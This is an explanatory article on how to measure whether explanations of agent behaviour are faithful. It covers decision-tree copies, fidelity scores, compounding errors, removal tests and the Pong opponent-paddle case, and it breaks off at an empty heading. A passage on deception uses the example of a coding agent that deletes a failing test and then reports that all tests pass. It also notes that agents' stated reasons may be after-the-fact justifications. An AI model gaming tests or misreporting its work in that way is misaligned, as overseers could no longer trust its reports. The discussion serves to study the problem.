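# How to measure whether an explanation of agent behavior is faithful

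## Agents, explanations and faithfulness

An explanation of an AI agent is a readable account of why the agent acts as it does. The agent may be a network that plays a video game, a controller that moves a robot arm, or a language model that searches the web and edits files. The explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the agent decides or what it will do. Most research on the subject comes from work on language models and from explainable reinforcement learning, where researchers try to make agents that learn by trial and error understandable.

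A developer uses an explanation of an agent's behavior to find the cause of a fault. A lender in the United States who refuses a loan must by law state the principal reasons, and these must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A safety researcher may want to know whether an agent pursues the goal its designers intended. An unfaithful explanation misleads all three, so it matters whether anyone can measure faithfulness.

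### States, actions and policies

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a small game that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. On a map of square tiles, farmers till the soil and fetch water. Skeletons roam the map and try to kill everyone else. Soldiers protect the farmers, and a trained agent controls one soldier.

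A state is the situation at one moment, which here means where every farmer, soldier and skeleton stands. An action is a move available to the agent, such as a step north or an attack. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, which is fully specified by its numbers, but nobody can read the rule from them. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy.

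Reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Suppose the soldier gains one point for every skeleton it kills and loses ten for every farmer who dies. Training adjusts the policy over many runs to raise the expected total reward. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives that total as the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

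The state distribution is how often each state occurs in the set used to test an agent or an explanation. A soldier that holds the bridge well hardly ever sees a skeleton among the crops, so a test set recorded from its own runs will contain almost no such states. A good score on that set is therefore little evidence of what happens in them.

The same scheme fits a language model that uses tools, with small adjustments. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, the state is the task prompt plus the history so far, and an action is a tool call, a reasoning step or a final answer. The tools belong to the environment, as the bridge does in the game. The policy consists of the language model and the scaffold, the surrounding program that handles prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls. An explanation of the model alone can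 therefore miss part of what determines the agent's actions.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms slightly differently. The state is the full condition of the world, and the agent observes only part of it. The paper separates text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions that query a tool or change something. The agent receives a reward when it completes the task, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. Under either scheme, the agent's written reasoning enters the history and so can shape the next action, but it also reads like an explanation of that action.

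### Forms of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them. Five forms of explanation matter most for what follows.

A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable policy trained to copy the agent. It is usually a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. For example, if a skeleton is within three tiles of a farmer, the action is to attack. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image the agent receives, showing what influenced a choice. In a Ms. Pac-Man example that Saulières reproduces, the map highlights the player's character and the pills along the right-hand path when the agent moves right.

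A counterfactual state is similar to the real one, but the agent would have acted differently in it. If the farmer had stood three tiles nearer, the soldier would have attacked the nearest skeleton instead of walking north. Selected clips of behavior use examples to give an overview of the policy. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for instance, uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to pick out important states, and shows each with the moments before and after it. Explanations in words can come from a template, from a second language model that reads the record of a run, or from the agent itself. When a model explains its own behavior in words, the explanation is called a self-explanation.

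### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep it strictly separate from faithfulness. They warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

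They also invented a system to show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful. When a model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words in the text the model read, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are random.

The gap is wider with language models because they produce fluent text whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) traces the problem to training, which favors self-explanations that sound right to people. Agents built on these models have the same problem. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans and reasons an agent writes down may be after-the-fact justifications that played no part in causing the outcome. Having a different model do the explaining doesn't help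 much. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines a language model that narrates another agent's behavior as it runs, focusing on narration that scores well on every measure of quality but is wrong about the agent.

The terminology is inconsistent. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers that use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. "Fidelity" usually means the agreement between a surrogate policy and the agent it copies, but Cheng and colleagues use it for the result of a removal test, the change in an agent's performance after researchers disturb what an explanation marks as critical.

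### Behavior and process

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behavior on a given input, while Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's reasoning process. For example, an explanation might say that a soldier walks toward whichever farmer is in most danger. If this matches the soldier's moves in every state tested, it is faithful to behavior on those states. But the network may compute nothing about farmers and instead track skeletons, which always head for farmers on this map. In that case, the explanation is false as a description of the reasoning process, and it will fail on maps where skeletons go elsewhere.

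If a description of an agent's process implies the wrong actions, it must be wrong about the process, but it can imply the right actions and still be wrong about the process. Inferring the process from behavior requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They found that much existing practice relied on this assumption, and they left its truth for others to debate. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) criticizes tests for self-explanations over the same gap between behavior and process. Those tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine its weights or circuits, so the paper argues that they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

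The criticism is sound as a point about process, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know what the agent will do next week, provided next week's states resemble those in the test.

### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can check a claim about an agent's behavior by running the agent and observing what it does. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) checks each natural-language narrative against the recorded steps of the run, but such a record covers only the states the agent encountered.

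Explanations of an agent's decision process are harder to check. Engineers can grade an image classifier against photographs that people have labeled, but nobody can label the true causes of a network's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can only give an opinion about how a sensible reasoner would have decided, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

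Every weight in a neural network can be inspected, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far this goes toward explaining what the network computes. They trained very small networks on logical functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. Because the networks were so small, they could check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. They started from the network and looked for circuits (subsets of neurons and connections) that reproduce the output on their own, then for logic gates that those neurons might implement. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose values correspond to an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when an experimenter alters those values.

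Both searches found many explanations that fit perfectly. Different circuits had zero error, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm matched the network under every intervention. These explanations contradict one another about what the network computes, or where. The networks are toys, and stricter criteria, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, might rule out some of the explanations. But nobody could complete these searches on a network of useful size.

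Every measure of faithfulness is therefore a proxy. It tests for something that should accompany a faithful explanation, and it assumes that the two are connected. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no gold metric exists without a ground truth for the model's reasoning, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A planted-fault test avoids part of this problem. Researchers build a known defect into an agent and measure whether investigators find it, so at least one fact about the agent is certain beforehand.

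Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that because an explanation simplifies, it loses information and will fail on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### What sequences add

Researchers developed much of this thinking for systems that take one input and give one output, but an agent's actions change which states come next. If the soldier leaves the bridge, the next hundred states may be full of skeletons it would otherwise never have met, and an explanation that fitted the old states has to fit the new ones too. A similar problem arises with language-model agents when a misread tool result goes into the history and the agent acts on it ten steps later.

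In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) conclude that explanations of such agents should explain the trajectory. They compared feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence, with checking the whole recorded run against a list of behavioral requirements. Attribution showed which broad kinds of behavior were associated with success across many runs, but only the check of the record could reliably show which requirement the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Losing track of the state, for example, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Because a language model labeled the violations and the figure is a correlation, it is better evidence about where to look than about what caused the failures.

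A single action also reveals little about an agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers offer three candidate goals for the soldier: protect the villager, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible. One step north toward a skeleton fits all three. Gyevnar and Towers warn that because agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions, predicting the next one correctly may explain little over a long run. One of their alternatives is goal identification, in which people choose from a list the goal that an agent was trained to pursue.

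A rare choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a run lasts 500 steps and the outcome depends on whether the soldier crosses the bridge at step 212. An explanation that is wrong only at that step is correct at 99.8 percent of the steps but useless for explaining the outcome. Researchers have been slow to study this problem. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain a particular sequence of behavior, the fewest for any target in the survey.

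### Wrong goals, deception and incompetence

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from failing because the agent cannot do the task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, including an agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. The paper calls the training reward, R, the intended objective. In a changed environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little of R because it appears to optimize another reward, R′, which the paper calls its behavioral objective.

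To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two hypotheses about a trajectory τ. On one, something that pursues a reward produced it. The probability of τ is then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

an average over possible reward functions, each weighted by its prior probability η_agt(R). On the other, a policy with no goal produced it, and a matching average over such policies gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average over the agent's trajectories there.

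*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. One example shows how this differs from incompetence. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of competence that drew fewer penalties than following the wrong partner.

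The reward in that experiment was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where the goal people give the system poorly represents what they want. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a description that fits the agent's behavior, and several such descriptions may fit at once. They do not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

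Deception is harder to define. The traditional definition, causing someone to believe something false, also covers honest mistakes, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes, so some philosophers require intent. Definitions for AI systems often try to avoid that requirement. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaler's own and acts reasonably on it, in a way that benefits or could benefit the signaler. This definition still attributes a belief to the machine. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead considers how the machine behaves. Under its definition, an algorithm deceives when it leads someone to accept a false proposition but does not itself operate as though the proposition were true.

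Behavior is deceptive if it leads others to false beliefs that benefit the agent and are inconsistent with the agent's other actions. For example, a coding agent would be deceptive if it deleted a failing test and then reported that all the original tests pass. If it reported the same thing because it misread the log, that would be incompetence rather than deception.

Behavior that looks deceptive does not establish a deceptive process. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like a cover-up, but the system did not select silence for its effect on anyone. He suggests comparing how often a model denies a trade it made, which protects the gains, with how often it confesses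 to a trade it never made, which brings nothing. If the model makes false statements mainly when they bring an advantage, the advantage is probably part of the cause.

A wrong goal and deception can also occur separately. A soldier that abandons the farmers to hunt skeletons pursues the wrong goal openly, and a poker program that bluffs deceives its opponents in pursuit of the goal its designers chose.

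### Four families of measure

Researchers have four main kinds of substitute for the missing answer key:

- Fidelity: how often a surrogate policy chooses the same action as the agent.
- Removal tests: how much the agent changes when someone deletes or alters what the explanation marks as important.
- Simulatability: how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the agent's actions.
- Counterfactual prediction: how well an observer can predict what the agent would do if a stated feature of the situation were different.

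Even similar measures of faithfulness can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues studied three established measures, all of which alter a model's input and record the change in its output, and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute this to differences in which comparisons each measure counts, rather than to measurement error, because the general requirement that explanations be faithful does not specify which comparisons should count.

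## Fidelity: agreement between a copy and the agent

The fidelity of a surrogate policy depends on the states in which researchers compare it with the agent. If π is the agent's policy, π̂ the surrogate and d the state distribution, action fidelity is

F = E_{s∼d}[ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over d. In practice, researchers record a finite set of states and report the share in which the actions match. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses this form. A decision tree that picks the same move as the soldier in 4,900 of 5,000 recorded states has an action fidelity of 98 percent on those states.

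The distribution d usually comes from the agent's own runs, but the same tree will score differently on states recorded while the tree is in control or while someone is interfering with the agent.

Even with d stated, a high fidelity score can mean very little. Qian and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing simulation. In both Atari games, the agent trained with the algorithm A2C chose the same action throughout its recorded run (173,506 states in MsPacman). A tree with a single leaf copies such an agent perfectly, so they rightly set these results aside as uninformative. The problem is easier to miss when an agent strongly favors one action but sometimes takes others. If the soldier walks north in 90 percent of states, the rule "always walk north" scores 90 percent, so a tree that scores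 95 percent has only halved the rule's error rate.

The size of the copy also matters, because a large enough tree can imitate almost anything but nobody can read it. *ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three questions but reports fidelity and return for the full trees, so the scores don't describe the policy the reader sees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by capping the size before measuring anything. Its 64-node programs matched or beat the original network's score on six of eight Atari games, but no program of that size could control two of the simulated walking robots tested.

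### Small errors over long runs

An agreement of 98 percent is a rate per step. If disagreements were independent, a 100-step run would have about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none, and a 500-step run about a 1 in 24,000 chance. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without a disagreement, the copy would need to match the agent on about 99.9 percent of steps.

Disagreements between a copy and the agent are rarely independent, so the same action fidelity can come from very different patterns of error. Suppose the copy matches the agent on 98 percent of steps, and each run has 100 steps. If all the disagreements fall in two runs out of every hundred, 98 percent of runs contain none. If every run contains exactly two, no run is free of them. Anyone who cares about whole runs should therefore ask for the share of runs without a disagreement as well as the share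 of steps.

So far the agent has been in control and the copy has only been guessing along. Things get worse when the copy acts, because one wrong move leads to a state the agent would not have reached, where the copy has had no practice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, and let ε be the rate of disagreement on the states that the agent visits. Then

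J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the chance that the copy departs from the agent somewhere in T steps is at most Tε, and once it has departed it can lose at most 1 on each of the T steps. With ε = 0.02 and T = 100, the bound on the extra loss is 200. A run can lose at most 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

It would be natural to suspect that the bound is far too pessimistic, but there are problems in which the loss really does grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a copy learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct item before it. When it runs on its own, it has to use its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes is then

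T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^{T+1})/(4ε) + 1/2.

This happens when there are two possible outputs and a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. For ε = 0.02 and T = 100, the formula gives about 38 wrong outputs. The same copy is right 98 percent of the time on the correct sequence and 62 percent of the time on its own sequence.

A better bound is available when ε is the rate of disagreement on the copy's own states:

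J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + uTε.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. The loss grows linearly with T if u stays small, as it does when the agent can recover from a wrong action within a few steps. If a soldier who steps the wrong way can lose at most 3, then 2 percent disagreement over 100 steps adds at most 6 to the loss. If the wrong step drops him off the bridge and puts him out of action, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. The linear bound also uses the error rate on the copy's own outputs, which is harder to keep low. In the sequence example, that rate is 38 percent.

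To reduce that number, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). Researchers first train a copy on the agent's runs. Then they let the copy act, record the states it reaches, and query the agent for the action it would take in each. They add these actions to the data and train the copy again. After several rounds, the data include the states that the copy's mistakes lead to.

These theorems are about imitation, but a person reading an explanation doesn't hand control to the tree. Which distribution of states matters depends on how the reader uses the tree. If they are watching the soldier and want to predict its next move, the tree needs to agree with the agent on the states the agent visits, because the reader sees where the soldier actually is after each step. If they want to work out where the soldier will be in a hundred steps, they have to feed the tree its own predictions,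 so its errors can compound.

### Weighting states by what is at stake

Plain agreement counts the step that decides a run no more than any other. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took the stakes into account when they trained the copy. Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger but draws training states in proportion to a weight,

w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s, a).

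Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V\*(s) is the expected total if the agent also chooses the first action itself. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state instead of its own choice.

We can use the same weights for scoring. Suppose there are 100 recorded states, one on the bridge and 99 in open fields. The worst action would lose the soldier 10 points on the bridge and 0.1 points in a field. Tree A is wrong in five of the field states, and tree B is wrong only on the bridge. Plain agreement is 95 percent for A and 99 percent for B, while weighted agreement is 97.5 percent for A and 49.7 percent for B.

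Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy can agree with the agent more often than another copy does, yet earn arbitrarily less reward. In a small constructed problem with runs of length T, the agent earns T. One copy disagrees with the agent on a share of states that shrinks toward zero as T grows, but earns nothing. Another disagrees on a share that does not shrink, but earns T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With T = 300 and α = 0.5, the copy that earns 0 has higher plain agreement than the copy that earns 299.5.

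If the worst action in the weighted loss is replaced with the action the copy takes, averaging the loss over the states the copy visits and multiplying by the episode length T gives exactly the difference in return between agent and copy. VIPER's weight is a cautious version of this because it counts every disagreement as the worst possible one.

Bastani and colleagues designed the method to produce a decision tree that could replace the network, because standard tools can verify a tree. In a toy version of Pong, they found a counterexample, lengthened the paddle slightly, and then proved that their tree never loses. Such a proof applies to the tree, but not to the network in states where the two differ.

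The weighting is less obviously right for explanation. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that it sacrifices agreement with the agent for reward. They extracted decision trees from agents trained on the strategy game StarCraft II. On a small map, trees from VIPER and from plain DAgger won almost equally often (77.8 and 77.2 percent of games), but the VIPER trees matched the agent in 66.0 percent of states and the DAgger trees in 71.7 percent. On the Atari version of Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weighting. They suggest that the reason may be their different kind of tree or poor estimates of Q\*.

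Weighting states can also be misleading when checking whether an agent has the wrong goal, because the weights come from the agent's training reward or from the agent's own estimates of it. For agents that produce no such estimates, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives each action, so a state gets more weight when the agent gives some action there a very low probability. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, the weights can reflect that mistake, and a state that matters for the intended goal may get almost no weight. Disagreements that barely affect the reward can also be informative. Whether the soldier passes a field on the left or the right may not change his score, but it may still show whether he is tracking farmers or skeletons.

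### Comparing returns instead of actions

The other common variant, return fidelity, compares total reward rather than single actions. It is the copy's average return divided by the agent's. Because the copy has to play whole games by itself, return fidelity accounts for errors that compound over a game.

A copy with higher action fidelity can earn a much lower return. In LunarLander, Qian and colleagues copied an agent trained with the DQN algorithm. Their decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give each action a probability, matched the agent in 73.0 percent of states and earned 198.4 percent of its return.

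Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic. That order suits someone who wants a readable controller, but it should be reversed for someone who wants to understand the DQN agent. A copy that earns 198 percent of the agent's return fails to describe the agent, just as one that earns 46 percent does. Even a return of 100 percent would be weak evidence of fidelity, because different behavior can earn the same return, as when one soldier guards the bridge and another hunts skeletons in the woods. The ratio is also hard to interpret where returns can be negative. The linear regression copies of the same lander, whose errors built up until the craft crashed, scored −1,471 percent.

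The same gap between the two measures appears in StarCraft, on a harder task where the agent controls eight marines in a battle. Liu and colleagues compared DAgger and VIPER with their own method, FIPE, which chooses which copy to keep by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the reward. They also tried FIPE with two forms of copy other than trees: a nearest-neighbor copy, which looks up the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the actions.

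| Copy | Agreement with the agent | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Nearest neighbor, FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Tree, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |

Each figure is an average over ten training sessions with 20 test games per session. Agreement is only 0.4 points higher in the third row than in the top row, but the share of games won is 78 points higher. The copy with the highest agreement wins less than a third as often as the support vector machine. All five copies disagree with the agent in between a fifth and a quarter of states, so the differences in games won must come largely from where they disagree and what those mistakes lead to. VIPER had the lowest agreement and the lowest reward here, which counts against the complaint that it gains reward by giving up agreement. Liu and colleagues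 think it discards too many samples to handle rare situations.

### Fidelity under attack

A fidelity score measured in calm conditions may not hold when conditions change. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to explain an agent that steers past obstacles toward a goal. Each node represents a cluster of similar states, with estimates of future reward and danger, and each arrow represents an action and the cluster it tends to lead to. Action fidelity is the share of the agent's actions that match the graph's predictions, measured over about 2,000 steps and averaged over five graphs.

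Action fidelity was 63.4 percent without interference and fell to 42.8 percent when the researchers attacked the agent at a rate of 50 percent. In the attack, they forced the agent to take harmful actions in states marked as dangerous in the graph. A separate hostile policy chose these actions.

Shefin and colleagues drew new graphs from runs recorded under attack, so the lower figure belongs to an explanation made for those conditions, not to an earlier explanation applied to unfamiliar states. Behavior under attack comes from two policies, only one of which is the agent's, and such a mixture is harder to summarize in a few nodes. A mixture of policies may also explain why fidelity was lower still, between 31.7 and 34.25 percent, for three agents with safety mechanisms that could change their behavior near danger. For one of these agents, the graph correctly identified the policy in charge,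 task or safety, 94.7 percent of the time, but the action only 31.7 percent.

Those agents were easier for people to follow than some others. Shefin and colleagues asked participants what an agent would probably do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach its goal safely. With the graphs, participants answered 77.4 percent of questions correctly for the protected agents and 60.4 percent for the attacked agents without protection. These questions are coarse, and the participants had also watched videos of the agents, so the result doesn't show that the graphs were accurate. But people can evidently answer questions about the outcome correctly even when the graph is wrong about two actions in three.

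### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is one of the most common tests for learning agents. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and return a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in Pong agents that nobody had reported before.

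Researchers built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions pass through readable stages. The system lists the objects on the screen and computes relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. A small network then uses these relations to choose an action, and VIPER turns that network into a decision tree. When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they saw that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

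This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and Kohler and colleagues report 99.9 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to watch.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects action fidelity. Suppose the agent moves up whenever the opponent's paddle is above the middle of the screen, and a copy moves up whenever the ball is. If both heights follow a bell curve with a correlation r, the two rules choose different actions in a share arccos(r)/π of states. For r = 0.999 that is 1.4 percent, so a copy that tracks the wrong object still has a fidelity of 98.6 percent. If the heights were unrelated (r = 0), the rules would differ in half of states. Real agents compare heights with their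 own paddle, which is usually near the ball, so close calls are more common and the disagreement in ordinary play is probably somewhat larger, though still easy to mistake for noise.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the suspicion on ordinary deep networks that see only the screen. In normal games these networks averaged 16.4 points more than the opponent, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Their saliency maps looked reassuring because they highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, as if the agent were aiming the ball past the opponent. When the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the scores of both the deep networks and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play.

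Everything the heat maps marked was relevant to the agent, including the opponent's paddle. But a heat map shows where an influence comes from, not how the network uses it, and viewers assumed the network used it in the way that made sense to them.

A network might fail when the paddle is missing simply because the screen looks strange. A second altered game helps address this concern. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Kohler and colleagues report that many policies also fail to carry over to this version.

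### Two repairs

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent.

Kohler and colleagues removed a Pong program's reliance on the opponent's paddle without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, uses DAgger or VIPER's variant of it to copy a network into a short Python program. The Pong program has six tests and scores 15.5. Most of the tests concern the ball, and the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's own paddle is the most important feature across the Pong programs. Only one test, which applies when the ball is toward the opponent's side, uses the height of the opponent's paddle. The researchers replaced that height with the ball's. The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped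 when the opponent stood still.

A single test out of six was enough to cause the trouble, and a ranking of features by importance would have put the ball first. This case favors readable copies. Reading the SCoBots tree first raised the suspicion, and reading the program showed which line to change, but the fidelity score helped with neither.

The edit repairs only the program, though, and doesn't prove that the network contains anything like that one test. The evidence about the networks comes from the altered games.

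### Wrong goal or lack of skill?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong flaw goal misalignment, and compare it with the agent of Langosco and colleagues that ran past the coin to the end of the level. The comparison is only partly convincing, because that agent still did something recognizable, and did it well, when the coin moved. A Pong agent facing an invisible opponent can't catch the ball and plays at the level of chance, as one would expect of an agent with no goal.

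The agent might instead be trying to keep its paddle level with the opponent's. The game with the motionless opponent can test this, but the experiment with the invisible opponent can't, because the agent can't match a paddle it can't see. If the agent does this well, its paddle should settle at the motionless opponent's height and stay there. If the agent is lost, its paddle should wander. The score is bad in both cases, but a log of paddle positions would distinguish them.

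Even if the paddle does settle, the agent's goal could still be to return the ball, with the opponent serving as a poor gauge of where the ball is. The remedies are consistent with both readings. Removing the opponent from the inputs worked, as expected if the gauge was at fault. But Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for staying level with the ball, and those agents did not depend on the opponent either, as expected if the goal was at fault. On present evidence, "wrong cue" is the safer description because it accounts for everything observed without assuming that the agent has a skill nobody has shown.

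The submarine game Seaquest is a clearer case of an agent doing the wrong thing well. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies and not bringing divers to the surface. The agents learned to shoot, so the problem is a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the extracted program that sends the submarine up when there is a diver to save. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. This improvement lowers the program's action fidelity, because the new line sometimes overrides the action the network would have taken.

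## Removal tests: does the agent need what the explanation marks?

As the Pong example showed, a copy can agree with an agent in nearly every state and still follow the wrong object. Removal tests check more directly what the agent relies on. Researchers delete or alter what an explanation marks and measure how much the agent's behavior changes. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) already described this as the common way to check explanations of single decisions.

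### Deleting part of a state

To test an explanation of a single decision, researchers record how strongly the agent prefers the action it chose. Then they delete the part of the state that the explanation marks, for example by painting over a skeleton with the background color, and feed the altered state to the agent. A large drop in the preference for the original action is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

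Shanklin and colleagues give formulas for three measures of this kind. The formulas come from work on classifiers, but they carry over to agents if the chosen action takes the place of the predicted class. Let s(x) be the probability that the agent gives to its chosen action in state x, and let R be the part that the explanation marks. The first two measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

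sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because deleting R should make the agent's choice less likely. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because the agent should make nearly the same choice when it sees only R.

Suppose the soldier attacks with probability 0.90, and the explanation marks a skeleton beside a farmer. Deleting the skeleton lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Deleting everything except the skeleton lowers it only to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good scores. If there were a second skeleton beside another farmer, comprehensiveness might drop to 0.02, because the soldier would still have something to attack after the first was deleted. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the agent had a second reason for the same action, rather than that the explanation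 was wrong.

The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number φ for its influence. Researchers subtract an amount I from the features and compare the drop that the explanation predicts, φ·I, with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

E is the average over the changes the researchers choose to make, and lower infidelity is better. Suppose the skeleton and the farmer each count as 1 when present, and the explanation gives them scores of 0.5 and 0.1. If deleting the skeleton lowers the probability by 0.6, deleting the farmer lowers it by 0.1, and deleting both lowers it by 0.8, the squared errors are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and infidelity is about 0.017.

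A good comprehensiveness score is weak evidence of the agent's goal. A soldier that protects farmers and one that hunts skeletons both need to see the skeleton, so an explanation that marks the skeleton scores well for either. Deleting the farmers would help to tell the two soldiers apart, because only the protector should become less likely to attack. The sufficiency test deletes the farmers along with everything else the explanation leaves unmarked, which makes the result hard to interpret.

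Removal tests are also somewhat circular when the explanation is a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that such maps are themselves made by slightly altering the image. One common method blurs each region in turn and records how the policy changes. Another masks whole objects and records the change in the agent's estimates of future reward. A removal test largely repeats the measurement that produced the map, although it deletes all the marked regions together rather than one at a time.

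### Randomizing critical steps

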